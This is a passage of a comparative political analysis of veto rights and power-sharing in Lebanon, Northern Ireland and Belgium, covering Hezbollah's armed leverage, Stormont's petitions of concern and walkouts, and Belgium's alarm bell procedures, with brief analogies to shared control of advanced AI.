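Lebanon alone can't establish that fixed shares cause civil war, because its disputes over shares coincided with the presence of armed Palestinians and interference by neighbors. Without guaranteed representation, its communities might have fought sooner. But Lebanon does show that temporary shares can last a century and that adjusting them doesn't necessarily make a country governable, since the longest vacancies came after Taif had made the seats equal.

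### What weapons do to a veto

A party that loses a vote can resign, protest or wait for the next election. An armed party can also fight, so its rivals have to consider that risk before they vote. Suppose a cabinet majority values a decision at 10 and the harm from fighting over it at 30. It should go ahead only if it thinks the risk of fighting is below one in three. The armed party can therefore stop decisions on any subject, even without a blocking third of cabinet seats. Hezbollah didn't have a blocking third in May 2008, when the cabinet withdrew the ban on its communications network. In a joint AI project, a member that could seize the data centers would have the same advantage over its partners, whatever its share of the votes.

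Hezbollah's threats became less effective after it suffered heavy losses in its 2024 war with Israel. In January 2025 it endorsed Joseph Aoun, the army commander, who is not related to Michel Aoun, and he won 99 of the 128 votes. Analysts cited in IRIA's *Lebanon’s army chief elected as president after two years of political deadlock* (2025) said Hezbollah had little room to maneuver. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) mainly credits American and Saudi pressure with ending the vacancy, so Lebanon's politicians had again needed outside help to agree on a president.

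The new prime minister, Nawaf Salam, formed a cabinet of 24, in which nine ministers would make a blocking third. Dawn reported that Amal chose four ministers, including the finance minister, and approved a fifth. The French research institute IRIS said that one of the new government's major successes was that no party had a blocking third.

The cabinet could now outvote Hezbollah on its weapons. On August 5, 2025, it endorsed the principle that only the state may hold arms (Young, 2025, *Hezbollah’s Margin is Tightening*). Hezbollah's leader, Naim Qassem, threatened civil war, according to GIS Reports' *Hezbollah’s refusal to disarm risks Lebanon’s stability*. In September the cabinet "welcomed" the army's four-phase disarmament plan without fully endorsing it. After a new war with Israel began in March 2026, the government declared Hezbollah's military activities illegal, and a framework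 deal with Israel in June also called for disarmament.

A dispute over explosives seized from a Hezbollah truck shows how much influence the party still has. In October 2026 the cabinet postponed sending the case to the Judicial Council, the court for national security crimes. The speaker of parliament, Nabih Berri of Amal, had reportedly advised against provoking a confrontation. Hezbollah and Amal ministers attended the session after receiving guarantees against a surprise vote, according to media reports summarized in Naharnet's *All you need to know about Thursday's Cabinet session* (2026). Ministers from the Lebanese Forces, a Christian party, walked out in protest.

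The threat had delayed the decision by about six weeks, but on December 1 the cabinet sent the case to the court. Hezbollah's two ministers walked out (Naharnet, *Cabinet refers Dahr al-Baidar case to Judicial Council as Hezbollah ministers walk*, 2026), and its supporters blocked roads around Beirut. In a statement, the party accused the government of bringing Lebanon to "the brink of internal explosion" (Naharnet, *Hezbollah says Lebanon govt move on explosives case a 'decision of discord'*, 2026).

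Disarming Hezbollah will be much harder than outvoting it. President Aoun insisted in November that the state would fully establish its monopoly on arms, but he ruled out a clash with Hezbollah, as Naharnet's *Aoun says Hezbollah must disarm if it truly cares about Lebanon, Shiites* (2026) reported. The state therefore has to persuade Hezbollah to disarm. Hezbollah says it needs weapons against Israeli forces occupying the south, and disarming would also weaken it in every later dispute at home. The government can promise to protect Shiites and their share of power, but it faces a commitment problem because Hezbollah could not enforce that promise once it had disarmed.

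### The postponed election

Lebanon was due to elect a new parliament in May 2026. On March 9, with Israeli aircraft bombing Beirut's suburbs and about 800,000 people displaced, the existing parliament voted 76 to 41, with four abstentions, to extend its own term by two years. *An Extension Under Fire* (Kayssi, 2026) reports that nobody at the session argued for voting on schedule, but deputies disagreed about how long the delay should be. The main Christian parties wanted a shorter one, and deputies suggested two, four or six months, or a year as a compromise. The speaker, Nabih Berri, put only the two-year extension to a vote.

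Reserving offices by sect made it more dangerous to let parliament's term expire. The Shiite speaker's post would have become vacant, and if the government had then fallen, the Sunni prime minister would have stayed on only as a caretaker, leaving the Maronite president as the only leader with full powers in the middle of a war.

This was a reason to extend parliament's term, but it did not require two years. Parliament had been considering an extension before the fighting began (Elimam and Choukeir, 2026, *Lebanon parliament extends its own mandate for two years as war intensifies*). Kayssi points out that a long delay gives Hezbollah time to recover from public anger over the war. It also means the parliament elected in 2028 will choose the next president. The vote also showed how limited the formal vetoes are. Three of the largest Christian parties opposed the extension but could not block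 it, because the special majority for major decisions applies in the cabinet, not in parliament.

Lebanese parliaments have often outlasted their terms. The one elected in 1972 sat throughout the civil war, and the one elected in 2009 stayed until 2018. Libnanews' *Législatives* (2026) reported that by October 2026 politicians had reopened the electoral law and were considering ten proposals. They disagreed about how Lebanese living abroad should vote, and some already feared another postponement.

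## Northern Ireland: vetoes, walkouts and reform

Unlike Lebanon, which fixes each sect's share of seats in advance, Northern Ireland lets voters decide the shares and then gives its two main communities vetoes. Unionists, who are mostly Protestant, want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom. Nationalists, who are mostly Catholic, want it to join the Republic of Ireland. Thirty years of conflict over this killed more than 3,500 people. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 left the question to a future referendum and, in the meantime, created a shared government at Stormont, in Belfast.

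### The 1998 institutions

Voters elect the Assembly by proportional representation, and each member registers as unionist, nationalist or "other". Parties then take turns choosing ministries under the d'Hondt formula. Each turn goes to the party with the highest figure after its seats are divided by one more than the number of ministries it already holds. Rivals therefore share an executive without having to negotiate a coalition.

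The First Minister and deputy First Minister lead the executive and have equal powers, despite their titles. At first the Assembly elected them as a pair, and they needed the support of most unionist members and most nationalist members. Since 2007 the largest party has nominated the First Minister, and the largest party from the other community has nominated the deputy. Those parties are now the nationalist Sinn Féin and the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP). Critics say the new rule gave each of them a veto over forming an executive, but FactCheckNI points out that with their present seats either party could block one under the old rule too.

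Some decisions, including the budget and the choice of Speaker, always need cross-community consent. A proposal can get it in either of two ways:

- a majority of all members voting, including a majority of unionists and a majority of nationalists;
- 60% of all members voting, including at least 40% of unionists and 40% of nationalists.

The petition of concern allowed any 30 of the Assembly's 108 members to extend this requirement to any other vote. A separate rule lets three ministers demand a cross-community vote in the executive.

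A walkout stops the whole government, whereas a petition can block only a single proposal. If either First Minister resigns, the other loses office too, and the executive can't return until both parties nominate again. Sinn Féin and the DUP can each use this power over any grievance, including one that Stormont has no authority to settle.

### Three suspensions

Stormont has had three long breaks: 2002 to 2007, 2017 to 2020, and 2022 to early 2024. The British government imposed the first after police alleged that republicans were spying at Stormont and unionists threatened to leave. The second began when Sinn Féin's deputy First Minister resigned in January 2017 over a mismanaged heating subsidy. The third began when the DUP's First Minister resigned in February 2022 in protest at post-Brexit trading rules. Together the breaks lasted about nine and a half years, more than a third of the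 time since Stormont took up its powers in December 1999. During them, civil servants mostly ran the departments, and British ministers made some decisions.

Both resignations brought concessions. The 2020 deal that ended Sinn Féin's boycott promised official recognition for the Irish language, and the DUP returned in 2024 after London offered to reduce checks on goods from Great Britain. Voters have not punished either party much. The Institute for Government's *Northern Ireland’s “government in name only” is failing to deliver* observes that the dominant parties don't seem to suffer for poor results. If a party can win concessions by walking out and still keep its voters, it has good reason to walk out again.

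### Political violence since 1998

The conflict had killed almost 120 people a year on average. In August 1998, four months after the agreement, a republican splinter group killed 29 people with a bomb in Omagh. Paramilitaries also kept attacking people in their own communities. But political killings fell to single figures in 2004 and stayed there for at least the next two decades. In *Reform of Stormont*, Kelly, Renwick and Whysall (2025) contrast this lasting peace with institutions that did not function for much of the period.

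It is hard to credit the Assembly's daily work with the peace, because violence stayed low while Stormont was suspended, and the Irish Republican Army (IRA) gave up its weapons in 2005, in the middle of the longest suspension. The main ceasefires also came before the agreement, which did much more than set up power-sharing. It released prisoners, led to a reformed police force, and gave the British and Irish governments a continuing role as guarantors. McCulloch (2017), in *The Use and Abuse of Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Systems*, argues that Northern Ireland's stability would be impossible without power-sharing. The record is consistent with that claim if stability depended on each side's confidence that nobody would govern without it, even when no shared government was sitting. But one case isn't enough to separate the effect of that confidence from the effects of the rest of the settlement.

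Northern Ireland also had an unusually comfortable fallback. When Stormont closed, hospitals stayed open and the British government kept funding public services. This made walkouts less dangerous, but it also gave the parties less reason to avoid them. Groups sharing control of advanced AI might have no outside government to take over if one of them walked out.

### The 159 petitions

*Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025), an article on when such vetoes are justified, counts 159 petitions of concern between 1998 and 2017.

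| Subject | Petitions |
|---|---|
| Welfare reform | 19 |
| Justice | 13 |
| Local government reform | 10 |
| Irish language | 9 |
| Planning reform | 7 |
| Same-sex marriage | 5 |
| Flags | 4 |
| Rights of Travellers, a traditionally nomadic minority | 4 |
| Bill of Rights | 2 |
| Abortion | 2 |
| Subjects the article does not itemize | 84 |

The total includes repeated petitions on the same bill, four that the Speaker's office did not accept, and three without enough signatures. Counts by subject are less reliable than the total. McCulloch finds 158 petitions up to 2016, almost the same number, but 48 of them concern a single welfare bill because the DUP petitioned separately against 46 amendments to it.

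Use of the petition grew quickly. McCulloch counts seven before the 2002 suspension, 33 from 2007 to 2011, and 118 from 2011 to 2016. In the first period no party had the 30 members it needed to act alone. From 2007 only the DUP had enough. It signed more than 70 petitions between 2011 and 2016, most without support from any other party.

The effect on legislation is less clear. *Petitions of Concern* (Schwartz, 2014) found that most petitions up to March 2013 blocked motions with no immediate legislative consequences. The 24 aimed at legislation concerned only eight bills. The Assembly had passed 86 laws since 2007, compared with 101 in the Scottish Parliament, which had wider powers and no such veto. These figures suggest that petitions did not paralyse lawmaking in general, but they omit any bills that ministers never introduced because they expected a petition.

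### Which petitions were abuses

Schwartz, a legal scholar, thinks three kinds of decision deserve protection in Northern Ireland: those about language, culture and symbols; the legacy of the conflict; and the institutions the Good Friday Agreement created. By this standard, every side has misused the petition of concern. In 2013 Sinn Féin joined Alliance and the Greens, two parties outside both communities, to block an amendment that would have tightened the law on abortion. Schwartz calls the result a victory for progressive politics but sees nothing distinctly unionist or nationalist about the question.

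The DUP's petitions on abortion and same-sex marriage raise the same difficulty. Its former leader Arlene Foster said nationalists had written to promise the party their votes because it opposed abortion. *Veto Rights* takes this as a sign that the issue was not a vital interest of unionism. A DUP member told McCulloch that traditional marriage was a vital interest for most people in both communities. If so, unionists hardly needed a special veto to defend it. The party petitioned against all five motions for same-sex marriage between 2011 and 2016. The British Parliament then legislated for same-sex marriage in 2019, while the Assembly was suspended, so the veto protected the status quo only while the Assembly made the decision.

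McCulloch defends the petition's overall record. She compared its subjects with the lists of protected matters in other countries' constitutions. About 70% of the topics from 2011 to 2016 matched those lists, including whether driving licences should carry the British flag. Another 12% concerned equality for groups other than the two communities, and 18% were questionable, including petitions by the DUP and Sinn Féin to block investigations of their own members.

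However, she calculated her percentages by topic, and the welfare bill, one of the 33 topics, accounts for 41% of the petitions. She also had to judge which interests were at stake, because the parties rarely mentioned any in debate. Even so, her figures are evidence against the view that most vetoes were cynical.

Restricting petitions to a fixed list of subjects would have prevented some of the abuses. But negotiators would have an incentive to make the list as long as possible, and nobody can foresee every dispute. McCulloch gives the example of a plan to widen the A5 road. It looks like ordinary transport policy, but it could also matter to people who want a united Ireland, because the road links the mainly nationalist city of Derry to Dublin.

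### The reforms of 2020 to 2022

The parties agreed in January 2020 to restrict the petition, as part of the deal that ended Sinn Féin's boycott, and a British law of 2022 put most of the changes into effect. The 30 signatures must now come from more than one party, and the petition must include written reasons. After a 14-day wait, at least 30 members must confirm that they still want the petition. Members can no longer use petitions to block disciplinary action against a colleague or motions with no legal or procedural effect. The Speaker and the deputy speakers can't sign petitions.

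Nobody tabled a petition between January 2020 and January 2022. The parties' promise to use petitions only as a last resort may have helped, but petitions had also become harder to table. The Assembly had shrunk from 108 members to 90 in 2017 while the threshold stayed at 30, and the DUP had fallen to 28 seats, so it would have needed a partner even under the old rules.

Parties could still walk out after the reforms, and the DUP did so in February 2022. The reforms may have made walkouts more attractive by making petitions harder to use, though no petition could have resolved the trade dispute behind the DUP's walkout.

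### The Irish-medium education bill

On November 24, 2026, a petition stopped a Sinn Féin bill that would have required the Department of Education to produce a workforce plan for schools that teach in Irish. According to Tuairisc.ie's *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i ndiaidh vóta i Stormont*, 43 of the 73 members present voted for the bill, enough for an ordinary majority. The DUP had announced the petition two weeks earlier, and the other unionist parties supported it.

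The bill was one vote short of 60%, but an extra vote from Alliance or a nationalist would not have saved it, because it also needed the votes of at least 40% of unionists. The rule that a petition needs support from more than one party did not prevent this one, because the unionist parties agreed with one another. The rule is better at stopping one party from acting for its own advantage than at stopping a whole community from blocking something its rivals want.

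The two weeks were also a bad time to look for a compromise. An old dispute over Protestant Orange Order marches at Drumcree, near a nationalist area of Portadown, had flared up again. *Weekly Bulletin 14/11/26* (2026), on the Northern Irish political blog Slugger O'Toole, reported that the first opinion poll after the flare-up gave Sinn Féin the biggest jump ever recorded for one party. Neither side had much to gain from looking conciliatory. In June, unionists had also blocked a plan to raise the age of criminal responsibility, as Emerson described in *Unionists have begun to think of themselves as a minority* (2026). Unionists lost their Assembly majority in 2017, so they need vetoes more now than they did in 1998.

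Language appears on nearly every list of vital interests, so a rule that allowed petitions on listed subjects would have allowed this one. But the schools belong to the other community's culture, and it is much less obvious what unionists would have lost if the department had planned for more teachers.

### A test based on public reason

*Veto Rights* argues that a group should have to justify a veto to everyone it affects. The argument relies on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason, which holds that people who make fundamental decisions for a whole society should give reasons that others can accept as free and equal citizens. A group could defend a veto by appealing to equality or the rule of law, but not by saying that its scripture forbids something.

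Under the proposed test, a community would decide for itself whether a bill threatened one of its vital interests. It would then have to explain, in terms open to everyone, why the bill was unfair. If an independent body found the explanation inadequate, the veto would fail and the Assembly would decide by majority vote. The 2020 reforms require a statement of reasons, but nobody has the power to reject a bad one. Plans for a committee to examine petitions on equality grounds have not been carried out.

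An obvious objection is that a community's own view of its interests would no longer be decisive. Groups demand vetoes because they don't trust others to judge what they need. *Veto Rights* replies that a community would still decide what is vital to it, but that other people's interests must also count because a veto blocks a decision for the whole society. That is a good reason for outsiders to want the test, but less of a reason for a frightened minority to accept it, since they might believe that every available judge favors their rivals.

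Much would therefore depend on who the judges were and what standard they applied. *Veto Rights* suggests human rights law as the standard, since communities can't rewrite it to suit themselves. The paper suggests equality or human rights commissions as judges rather than courts, which can lose their reputation for neutrality when they settle political disputes. Such commissions normally can't issue binding decisions, so parties might ignore them.

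An example in the article shows what a minority could lose. Suppose a bill would let local councils allocate public housing, and one community objects because councils once discriminated against it. International law protects the right to housing but doesn't specify which level of government should run it, so the veto would fail. If the councils then discriminated, the victims could complain that their rights had been violated, but a veto would have protected them in advance. *Veto Rights* accepts this result, arguing that even laws compatible with human rights can't prevent every violation. But fear of future mistreatment is one of the main reasons minorities want vetoes, and in Northern Ireland housing discrimination was among the grievances that preceded the conflict.

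Schwartz had raised a related problem in 2014, which was that the test's effect would depend on how strictly the judges read it. If a veto required a likely breach of the European Convention on Human Rights, virtually none of the petitions up to then would have succeeded, but if a looser idea of equality were enough, almost any decision could be vetoed.

Groups defined by moral or religious conviction would find the test even harder to meet than unionists do, because unionists can defend much of what they want in terms of equal treatment. An opponent of creating digital minds that suffer could appeal to the prevention of suffering, which most people care about. But a believer who thinks that only God may create minds would have no admissible reason, because his real reason is a doctrine that others reject, even though it might matter more to him than anything a secular group wants to protect.

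Schwartz now proposes a less demanding rule. Reviewers would presume that a petition on flags, emblems, language or national identity was legitimate, but others could rebut this presumption by showing that the proposal would do no appreciable harm to the community that objected. At a Belfast seminar in December 2026, he suggested that the petition against the Irish-medium bill might fail because the harm to unionists looked "strained". He thinks some review by judges is inevitable, perhaps by a panel able to decide quickly. The rule is more suitable for groups that share few principles because it would let a community base its objection on its own culture or beliefs, although reviewers would still have to decide what counts as harm.

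### Voting power under cross-community rules

Members who register as "other" have a different complaint, because their votes count toward the overall total but not toward the required support from unionists and nationalists. At the same seminar, Schwartz updated a 2010 study of voting power, using the Banzhaf index described earlier and the related Penrose index. Slugger O'Toole's *Has Northern Ireland’s community veto problem been solved?* (2026) summarizes the results. When a vote requires cross-community consent instead of a simple majority, Alliance, the third-largest party, loses about 41 percentage points of absolute voting power and 24 points of its share of power. Sinn Féin, which used to gain from the rule, now loses absolute power too, as do the smaller parties, and only the DUP gains.

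The 2022 election results make it easy to see why. Sinn Féin won 27 of the 90 seats and the DUP won 25.

| | All seats | Unionist seats | Nationalist seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinn Féin and the DUP together | 52 of 90 | 25 of 37 | 27 of 35 |
| Everyone else | 38 of 90 | 12 of 37 | 8 of 35 |

If the DUP and Sinn Féin both support a proposal, it has a majority of all members, of unionists and of nationalists, so it passes however the other members vote. If the DUP opposes it, the other unionists make up only 32% of their bloc, short of the 40% required. The other nationalists can't reach 40% without Sinn Féin either. Alliance's 17 seats therefore make no difference when everyone votes. Under simple majority voting, those seats could often decide the result, so Alliance has lost more influence under the current rule as it has grown.

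Schwartz assumes that each party votes as a bloc, that independents act separately, and that every combination of parties is equally likely. Hostile parties don't vote like that, as noted earlier, so the 41 points measure the rule's bias, not how often Alliance would change a result. The loss applies only to votes under cross-community rules, and Alliance keeps its ordinary influence over other votes. Schwartz believes that requiring more than one party to sign a petition lets a wider range of policies pass. This helps everyone who wants change, including Alliance, but makes no difference to members registered as "other" once a cross-community vote takes place.

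This is a serious defect for groups with rival values. A veto reserved for two named communities protects their members and penalizes people who leave or never belonged. Since moral convictions can change, a settlement between two moral camps could soon leave a large group in Alliance's position.

### Plans to stop one party blocking an executive

At the start of 2026, four parties had an interest in changing the rules, but they differed on which ones. In March the Assembly voted 29 to 21 for a non-binding motion from the Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP), a smaller nationalist party, to give the two First Ministers equal titles. agendaNi reported that Sinn Féin and the DUP opposed the change. In May, Alliance published its own plan, which would give every member's vote equal weight and stop one party from collapsing the Assembly, according to Rayo's *Alliance Party launches plans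 to reform Northern Ireland's political institutions*.

Sinn Féin then surprised many observers by proposing to give up its own veto over forming an executive. Under the plan it launched in June, the largest nationalist and unionist parties would keep the right to nominate the two First Ministers, but if either refused, the right would pass to other parties. The plan would also prevent any party from blocking the election of a Speaker at an Assembly's first meeting. In *Sinn Féin’s plans for Stormont reform are historic. Naturally they’re being ignored*, Emerson (2026) called this opt-out power-sharing.

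The SDLP's plan, published on November 9, would also pass the nomination to the next eligible party. 4ni's *SDLP Unveils Three-Phase Plan To End Stormont Stalemate* (2026) reported that the plan would rename the leaders Joint First Ministers, remove extra vetoes inside the executive, and require the parties to agree on a program when they form a government. In the longer term, the SDLP would consider voluntary coalitions and less reliance on community designation.

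Both plans would make a walkout a much weaker threat. At present, if the DUP refuses to take part, nobody governs. Under either plan, a smaller unionist party could take its place, and the DUP's rivals would run the ministries without it.

Neither plan removes cross-community voting on the budget. If the Ulster Unionist Party, which won nine seats in 2022, replaced the DUP in the executive, the DUP would still hold about two-thirds of the unionist seats and could vote down every budget. Slugger O'Toole's *Sinn Fein now say they want to liberate the Assembly* (2026) asks how the new executive would deal with such votes, and whether members registered as "other" would get their own veto. Sinn Féin's document answers neither question. Replacing the DUP would also leave most unionist voters without a party in government, which is the kind of exclusion the 1998 agreement was meant to end. Defenders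 of the plan can answer that the DUP would have excluded itself and could come back.

The DUP has been cool toward the idea. Black's *Sinn Féin proposals aim to ‘remove ever-present threat of collapse’ at Stormont* reports that the party's leader, Gavin Robinson, said he would read Sinn Féin's proposals with interest but wanted a "reforming of the heart". He argued that no structure works if people approach it the wrong way. Sinn Féin's Michelle O'Neill, the First Minister, also conceded that new rules can't make anyone want to share power. But the rules affect how much damage an unwilling partner can do.

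The British Parliament could change the law without the DUP's consent. Lebanon has no such way out, because its reforms need the votes of the parties that benefit from the existing rules. In September, Ireland's prime minister planned to ask his British counterpart to consider removing the veto, according to The Irish Times' *Martin to raise North parties’ blocking veto at Burnham meeting* (2026). But unionists agreed to share power on the understanding that nobody could govern without them. If London removes that protection against their wishes, they will have less reason to trust later guarantees.

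The SDLP wants the most urgent changes before the Assembly election in May 2027. Its leader in the Assembly, Matthew O'Toole, told the Northern Ireland Affairs Committee in June (*Oral evidence*, 2026) that without reform there might be no executive after the election. If a more hardline unionist party gained seats, he said, the DUP might not dare to govern with Sinn Féin. He had also repeatedly asked both First Ministers to promise not to resign before the election, but neither had made that promise.

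Stormont can fail to govern even when nobody walks out. By late November 2026 the executive still had no budget for the financial year that had begun in April. O'Toole explained that if the Assembly passes no budget act, civil servants may authorize only 95% of the previous year's spending. The threat of that 5% cut had not produced a deal. Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 21/11/26* (2026) reported that Chris Bryant, the British government's Northern Ireland Secretary, had warned that he might have to set the budget himself. That would keep services running but also let the parties avoid responsibility for the cuts. In September, the Irish Times' *Stormont staggers on, but this is a dangerous moment for Northern Ireland* (2026) had found relations in the chamber about as bad as they could be, but little appetite for bringing power-sharing down.

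## Belgium: delay procedures and the transfer of powers to communities

Dutch speakers, who live mostly in Flanders in the north, make up roughly 60% of Belgium's population and hold a similar share of seats in the federal parliament. That is enough to outvote the French speakers of Wallonia and Brussels on every question, but several safeguards prevent this. The best known only delays a bill, unlike Northern Ireland's petition of concern, which can block one. Belgium has also given separate governments control over many of the subjects the two groups fought over. The country has never had a civil war over language, but forming a federal government has twice taken more than a year.

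### Equal ministers and double majorities

The constitution requires equal numbers of Dutch- and French-speaking ministers, not counting the prime minister, and the cabinet decides by consensus. According to *Minority Vetoes in Consociational Democracies* (Herenda, 2020), up to 90% of the laws parliament passes begin as government bills. Ministers from both groups have therefore usually agreed to a law before parliament debates it.

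This rule guarantees posts to French speakers, but not to the parties most of them voted for. From 2014 to 2018, the liberal MR supplied every French-speaking minister, although it had won only 20 of the 63 French-speaking seats.

Laws on the most sensitive subjects, including the powers of the regions and the organization of the Constitutional Court, need two-thirds of all votes and a majority in each language group. In 2010 the Chamber of Representatives, the lower house, had 88 Dutch-speaking and 62 French-speaking members. If all the Dutch speakers and 20 French speakers had voted for such a law, it would have failed despite 72% support. Thirty-one French speakers, about a fifth of the Chamber, could block such a law.

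### The alarm bell, step by step

The alarm bell covers all other bills except budgets. It works as follows:

1. After a committee has reported on a bill and before the final vote, three-quarters of one language group sign a motion explaining how the bill could seriously damage relations between the communities.
2. Parliament suspends the bill and sends the motion to the cabinet.
3. The cabinet has 30 days to give a reasoned opinion, and it can suggest amendments.
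4. Parliament votes on the opinion or on the amended bill. An ordinary majority is enough.
5. The same group can't use the procedure again on that bill.

In the 2010 Chamber, the first step of the alarm procedure required 66 Dutch speakers or 47 French speakers. French speakers therefore found it harder to delay an ordinary bill than to block a special one. The largest French-speaking party had 23 seats, so no party could have started the procedure alone, whereas the DUP could lodge its petitions without other parties.

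Formally, the majority can wait 30 days and then pass the bill anyway. The pressure to compromise comes from the cabinet, where both groups must accept the solution. *Veto Rights*, the article that proposed a public-reason test for vetoes, notes that a government that finds no solution will almost certainly have to resign. The prospect of resignation pushes parties that want to stay in office to compromise, but a party hoping for an early election might welcome it.

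### What happened in 2010

Herenda counts two uses of the alarm bell up to 2019, both against bills from individual members rather than the government. The second was in April 2010. The dates show that it did not lead to the fall of the government, although Herenda writes that it did.

The dispute concerned Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde (BHV), an electoral district that combined bilingual Brussels with 35 Flemish municipalities around it. French speakers in those suburbs could vote for French-speaking parties in Brussels, a right nobody else in Flanders had. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2003 that the district had to change, and Flemish parties wanted to split it.

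French speakers had already delayed the split for more than two years with another device, the conflict-of-interest procedure. According to CPCP (2019), a Belgian civic education group, this procedure lets one of the country's parliaments suspend a bill in another while they negotiate. Four parliaments used it in turn against the BHV bill.

In April 2010 the Flemish liberal party, Open VLD, left the coalition and demanded an immediate vote. Prime Minister Yves Leterme offered his resignation, and the government formally resigned on April 26 after last-minute mediation failed (Eurofound, August 2010). Three days later the French-speaking parties started the alarm procedure (AFP, *Belgium-Politics*, 2010). Parliament dissolved itself on May 6 (France 24, *Belgium*, 2010), long before the procedure's 30 days had passed.

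So the BHV dispute had already brought down the government when the alarm bell was triggered. The procedure stopped a possible vote that day, but it didn't test whether a cabinet that could still fall would have found a solution by the deadline. Open VLD may also have had motives unrelated to language. Fondation Robert Schuman's *Parliamentary elections in Belgium* (2010) reports that the party's partners and political analysts suspected it of provoking an early election to halt its decline in the polls.

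On April 29, the Flemish nationalist Ben Weyts tried to get around the delay by proposing a resolution telling the government to hold the election with the district already split. He pointed out that French speakers could use neither procedure against a resolution. The Chamber refused to treat the proposal as urgent (Belgian Chamber of Representatives, *Compte rendu intégral*, 2010).

Parliament split the district in 2012 as part of a larger bargain. Voters in six suburbs with special language rights kept the option of voting in Brussels, and Brussels got more money. The delays had given French speakers time to obtain these concessions in return for the split.

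### An alarm bell for religious and secular minorities

Belgium has a second, less well-known alarm bell procedure, which protects people from discrimination over their convictions. A 1971 law lets a quarter of the members of a community parliament object that a bill discriminates on ideological or philosophical grounds. If the presidents of the country's parliaments find the objection admissible, work on the bill stops until both federal chambers have examined it.

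Each community had a minority to protect. Among French speakers, practicing Christians feared the secular majority, and in Flanders, secular people feared the Christian majority. The Belgian Senate's *La procédure de la sonnette d'alarme idéologique et philosophique* (2023) found only six uses of the procedure in 50 years. The presidents rejected four as inadmissible. In the fifth case, the Flemish parliament amended its bill, and in the last, in 2020, the federal chambers examined and dismissed the complaint.

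The Senate called the procedure outdated and ineffective. French-speaking members were reluctant to judge a Flemish cultural bill because it looked like interference. Two dominant worldviews had also given way to many small ones. The report proposed that the Council of State, which advises on draft laws, assess such complaints within 30 days, after which the parliament concerned would decide for itself. The federal government has since drafted bills to repeal the old procedure, according to news.belgium. The procedure is an unusually close precedent for a veto held by moral groups, and the groups it was built for had largely dissolved within two generations.

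### Six state reforms

Belgium was a unitary state until 1970. It now has three communities (Flemish, French and German-speaking), which deal mainly with language and services to people, and three regions (Flanders, Wallonia and Brussels), which deal mainly with land and the economy.

| Reform | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Communities get cultural powers; alarm bell and double majorities begin |
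| 1980 | Communities add health and welfare services; Flanders and Wallonia get regional powers |
| 1988–89 | Education goes to the communities; Brussels becomes a region |
| 1993 | Constitution declares Belgium a federal state |
| 2001 | Regions get agriculture, local government and more tax powers |
| 2012–14 | Child benefits and parts of health and employment policy move; BHV is split |

Each transfer left fewer subjects on which one language group could outvote the other. A Flemish majority can't impose a curriculum on French-speaking schools, so French speakers don't need the power to veto one. Herenda notes that the Flemish budget is now larger than the federal one.

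In Brussels the communities share a territory. Both run schools there, and families can choose between them without registering as members of a group. Unlike Lebanon's system, this doesn't tie people to one community.

Transferring education to the communities also created new minorities, because secular parents in Flanders and Catholic parents in Wallonia lost their allies across the language border. The constitution has therefore guaranteed free choice of school since 1988, a right people can enforce in the Constitutional Court.

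Some moral questions stayed federal. When parliament legalized abortion in 1990, King Baudouin refused on grounds of conscience to sign the law. The cabinet declared him unable to reign and signed it in his place, and parliament restored him about a day and a half later. Opponents of abortion had no veto, because only language groups can use the federal alarm bell.

### Identity, complexity and further division

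The main national parties split along language lines between 1968 and 1978. Most Belgians can now vote only for politicians from their own language group, so a Flemish prime minister has little to gain by pleasing Wallonia. Separate schools and news media further separate the language groups. Splitting the Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde (BHV) electoral district removed one of the few places where a candidate could seek votes across the language border.

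The division of powers is also hard to operate. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, nine ministers at different levels of government had some responsibility for health. Goossens and Decock, writing about that year's constitutional politics, say the system seems to be reaching its limits. They also discuss a proposal for "confederalism", which would leave the central government with even less power.

It is less clear that autonomy caused the demand for more autonomy. Flemish nationalism was growing before 1970, and without the reforms it might have grown faster. But each reform gave politicians new institutions to lead and fewer reasons to defend the old ones. Deschouwer argues in *Falling Apart Together* that Belgian power-sharing came in waves, each settling one division while competition continued over the rest. Divisions over religion and class were easier to settle this way because the opposing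 groups lived on both sides of the language border.

The nationalist N-VA, whose statutes call for an independent Flemish republic, has led the federal government since February 2025. Prime Minister Bart De Wever is working to abolish the Senate, which represents the communities and regions. A committee took the first vote in March 2026 (Istasse, 2026, *La suppression du Sénat ne nécessitera-t-elle vraiment que huit votes ?*). The N-VA is pursuing its aims by seeking the demanding majorities the constitution requires, which might be a success for the system even if Belgium ends up with very little to govern jointly.

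### Years without a government

| Election | Days to a new government | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal, June 2010 | 541 | Six parties under Elio Di Rupo |
| Federal, May 2019 | 494 | Seven parties under Alexander De Croo |
| Federal, June 2024 | 239 | Five parties under De Wever |
| Brussels region, June 2024 | More than 600 | Seven parties, in February 2026 |

The constitution doesn't require a federal coalition to have a majority in both language groups. No coalition formed between 2007 and 2020 had a majority in both, but De Wever's later coalition did when it took office.

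The Brussels region has a stricter rule, which there protects the Dutch-speaking minority. Dutch speakers hold 17 of the 89 seats in the regional parliament, and a government normally needs a majority of them as well as of the French speakers. Nine members, a tenth of the parliament, can therefore delay the formation of a government for over a million people. After the 2024 election, the French-speaking Socialists refused to govern with the N-VA, while several Dutch-speaking parties wanted it in the coalition. The N-VA had only two seats, but few combinations of Dutch-speaking parties could reach nine without it.

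Some delays in forming a government had causes other than language. In the 2019 talks, parties also had to reconcile a Flemish electorate that had moved right with a Walloon one that had moved left. The length of the talks can also overstate how long Belgium lacked a working government, because in March 2020, more than six months before De Croo took office, parliament gave a minority government emergency powers to deal with the pandemic.

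### Why services continued

A Belgian government that resigns stays on as a caretaker. It can handle routine business, finish work under way and respond to emergencies, but it can't start major new policies. If there is no budget, parliament releases money in monthly portions based on the previous year's spending.

These limits can be flexible. During the 541 days, Leterme's caretakers chaired the Council of the European Union for six months, joined the military intervention in Libya with parliament's support, and rescued the bank Dexia. A year after the coalition's collapse, Blitz Quotidiano (2011) reported the newspaper *Le Soir*'s view that the unimaginable had happened, with the public accounts improving and the outgoing prime minister winning diplomatic credit.

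Meanwhile, community and regional governments ran the schools, public transport and most welfare services. Herenda calls these other levels of government "safety valves". The European Union managed trade policy, and because Belgium used the euro, a political crisis couldn't cause a run on a national currency.

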